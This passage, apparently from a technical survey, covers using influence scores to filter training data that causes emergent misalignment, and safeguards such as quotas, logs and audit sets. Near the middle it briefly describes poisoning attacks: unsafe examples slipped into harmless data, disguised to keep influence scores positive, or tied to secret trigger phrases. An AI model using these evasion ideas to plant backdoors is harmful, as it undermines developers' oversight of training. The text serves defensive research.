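Developers can also use influence scores to prevent unwanted behavior. The target is then a set of harmful responses. A high score means that a training example encourages those responses, so the filter removes the highest-scoring examples instead of those with negative scores.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly much more widely. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and a judge model rated about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions as misaligned. The researchers scored every example, removed a fifth of them, and retrained from the start, running each version 12 times.

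| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence on misalignment | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence on misalignment | almost 55% |

In the last row, all of the roughly 1,200 examples removed were bad advice, yet removing them made the model worse. The remaining data contained a higher proportion of the most damaging examples. Training for the original number of steps made little difference, so the smaller dataset does not explain the decline.

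Removing the most influential examples helped only modestly, and models trained only on low-influence examples still became misaligned. When the whole dataset was bad advice, finding the worst examples was less useful than not training on the dataset would have been.

WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. Removing the examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect on the all-bad dataset. On a dataset that was half good advice, it separated good from bad almost perfectly, and far better than the influence scores did, yet filtering by influence reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's ratings. How harmful an example looks is therefore different from how much it changes the model, and a developer has reason to check both.

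Jiao and colleagues found that influence scores had an advantage in a more typical setting, where a large harmless collection contained a few unsafe examples. In one version of their test, they removed the 30 examples that the LESS method ranked as most suspicious and retrained the model. This improved safety more than removing the examples chosen by ordinary detectors.

Harmful behavior can take many forms, so influence estimates based on a few target responses may reflect the wording of those responses more than what they have in common. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the target responses with a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", then estimated how much each training example strengthened that trait. On four datasets that were half benign and half misaligned, retraining without the highest-scoring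 examples weakened the trait. A simplified version that needs no gradients took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions.

These experiments all scored data after the training run or outside it, and removed a chosen number of examples. The reinforcement-learning test on toxic text dropped every response with a negative score, which is closer to discarding all examples with negative estimated influence during training.

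Filtering for safety can reduce a model's abilities. Paulo and colleagues found that models trained on only the least influential fifth of the bad-advice data gave bad advice less often in the original domain too, in just under 80% of answers, down from about 95%. They had learned the narrow task less thoroughly. That skill is unwanted, but the same effect could remove useful knowledge if a developer were filtering medical or security data.

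A filter may also drop refusals that resemble unsafe replies. It is also plausible that a model that has seen little abusive text would be worse at recognizing it, but none of these experiments measured this.

People can also try to fool the scores, so a positive score is poor evidence that a document is safe. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) considers an attacker who slips a few unsafe examples into a harmless dataset, and it uses influence on known unsafe behavior to find them. An attacker who can guess the target set could also surround harmful content with text that resembles the target, which would keep the document's total score positive. Scores computed on ordinary target texts can also miss examples that rely on a secret trigger phrase.

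### Safeguards

Quotas have the best evidence. Setting separate targets and reserving places for each source raised LOOM's average by 1.3 points and lowered its MMLU score by only 0.2 points. The quota has to apply to the examples kept. When a *DAiSy* run balanced only the candidates across six languages, the Chinese share of the selected text still rose from 15% to 32%.

Selecting examples for quality can change behavior even when their topics are balanced. Zeng and colleagues tested a selector that penalizes differences between the chosen examples and the whole pool in topic, style or use of refusals. Balancing topics alone removed only about an eighth of the change in answer length that came with selecting for quality. Balancing all three removed about three-quarters of it and lowered the task score by only 0.2 points. It also gave up most of the improvement on harmful requests, because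 matching the pool preserves its faults.

The same researchers tried a related correction for training in stages. It favors skills that were previously chosen less often, penalizes choosing the same kind of example repeatedly, and uses a small sample of possible future tasks. The model's score on its worst task rose to 53.1, compared with 49.8 for random selection. Its score on the current stage was 61.4, one point lower than with the gradient selector. A developer would need some idea of the future tasks to build the sample.

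Averaging scores over time can reduce noise, but it also makes a selector slower to respond to changes in the model. *DAiSy* tested this by limiting the pool to 10 billion tokens, so that the model had to reuse text. With the two longest averaging periods, roughly 400 and 4,000 steps, the selector kept returning to the same documents and the model began to overfit after about 20 billion tokens. Averaging over about 40 steps worked best. With almost no averaging, the model did not overfit, but the predictions were less accurate.

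Giving low-scoring examples a small weight keeps some of their information in the update. The version of LOOM that reweights the whole batch can still set weights to zero, so it does not guarantee this. Protecting rare data would require a minimum weight, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

Randomly keeping some low scorers would have a similar effect over many steps. If a rule keeps one in ten of the examples it would otherwise drop, a group of 1,000 useful texts that all score below zero still contributes about 100. OPUS's weighted sampling also lets some low-scoring examples through, but its experiments compared benchmark scores and didn't measure how much of each rare group was kept, so the benefit for rare data is still a calculation without experimental support.

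A log of dropped examples takes little effort and can reveal a skew early. Suppose a source makes up 5% of the candidates and a program keeps 64 examples per step. The expected number from that source is about three per step, too few to learn much from a single step. Over 100 steps, without a skew, the program should keep about 320, give or take 17. If it has kept only 256, the rule is dropping that source disproportionately. The counts by topic and language in *DAiSy*, and by type of answer in Zeng and colleagues' work, are audits of this kind. They require labels, which developers often lack for dialects and viewpoints. Without labels, someone has to read a sample of what the rule dropped alongside a random sample of the whole collection.

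Logs record which examples the model missed, but developers need an audit set that isn't used for selection to tell whether missing them did any harm. It needs separate results for each language, skill and kind of behavior that matters. Separate held-out losses showed the damage to five languages in the multilingual run, and separate refusal tests showed differences that did not appear in the task scores. The audit set stays informative only if developers use it sparingly, because it becomes another target set if they keep adjusting the selection rule until the audit results look good.
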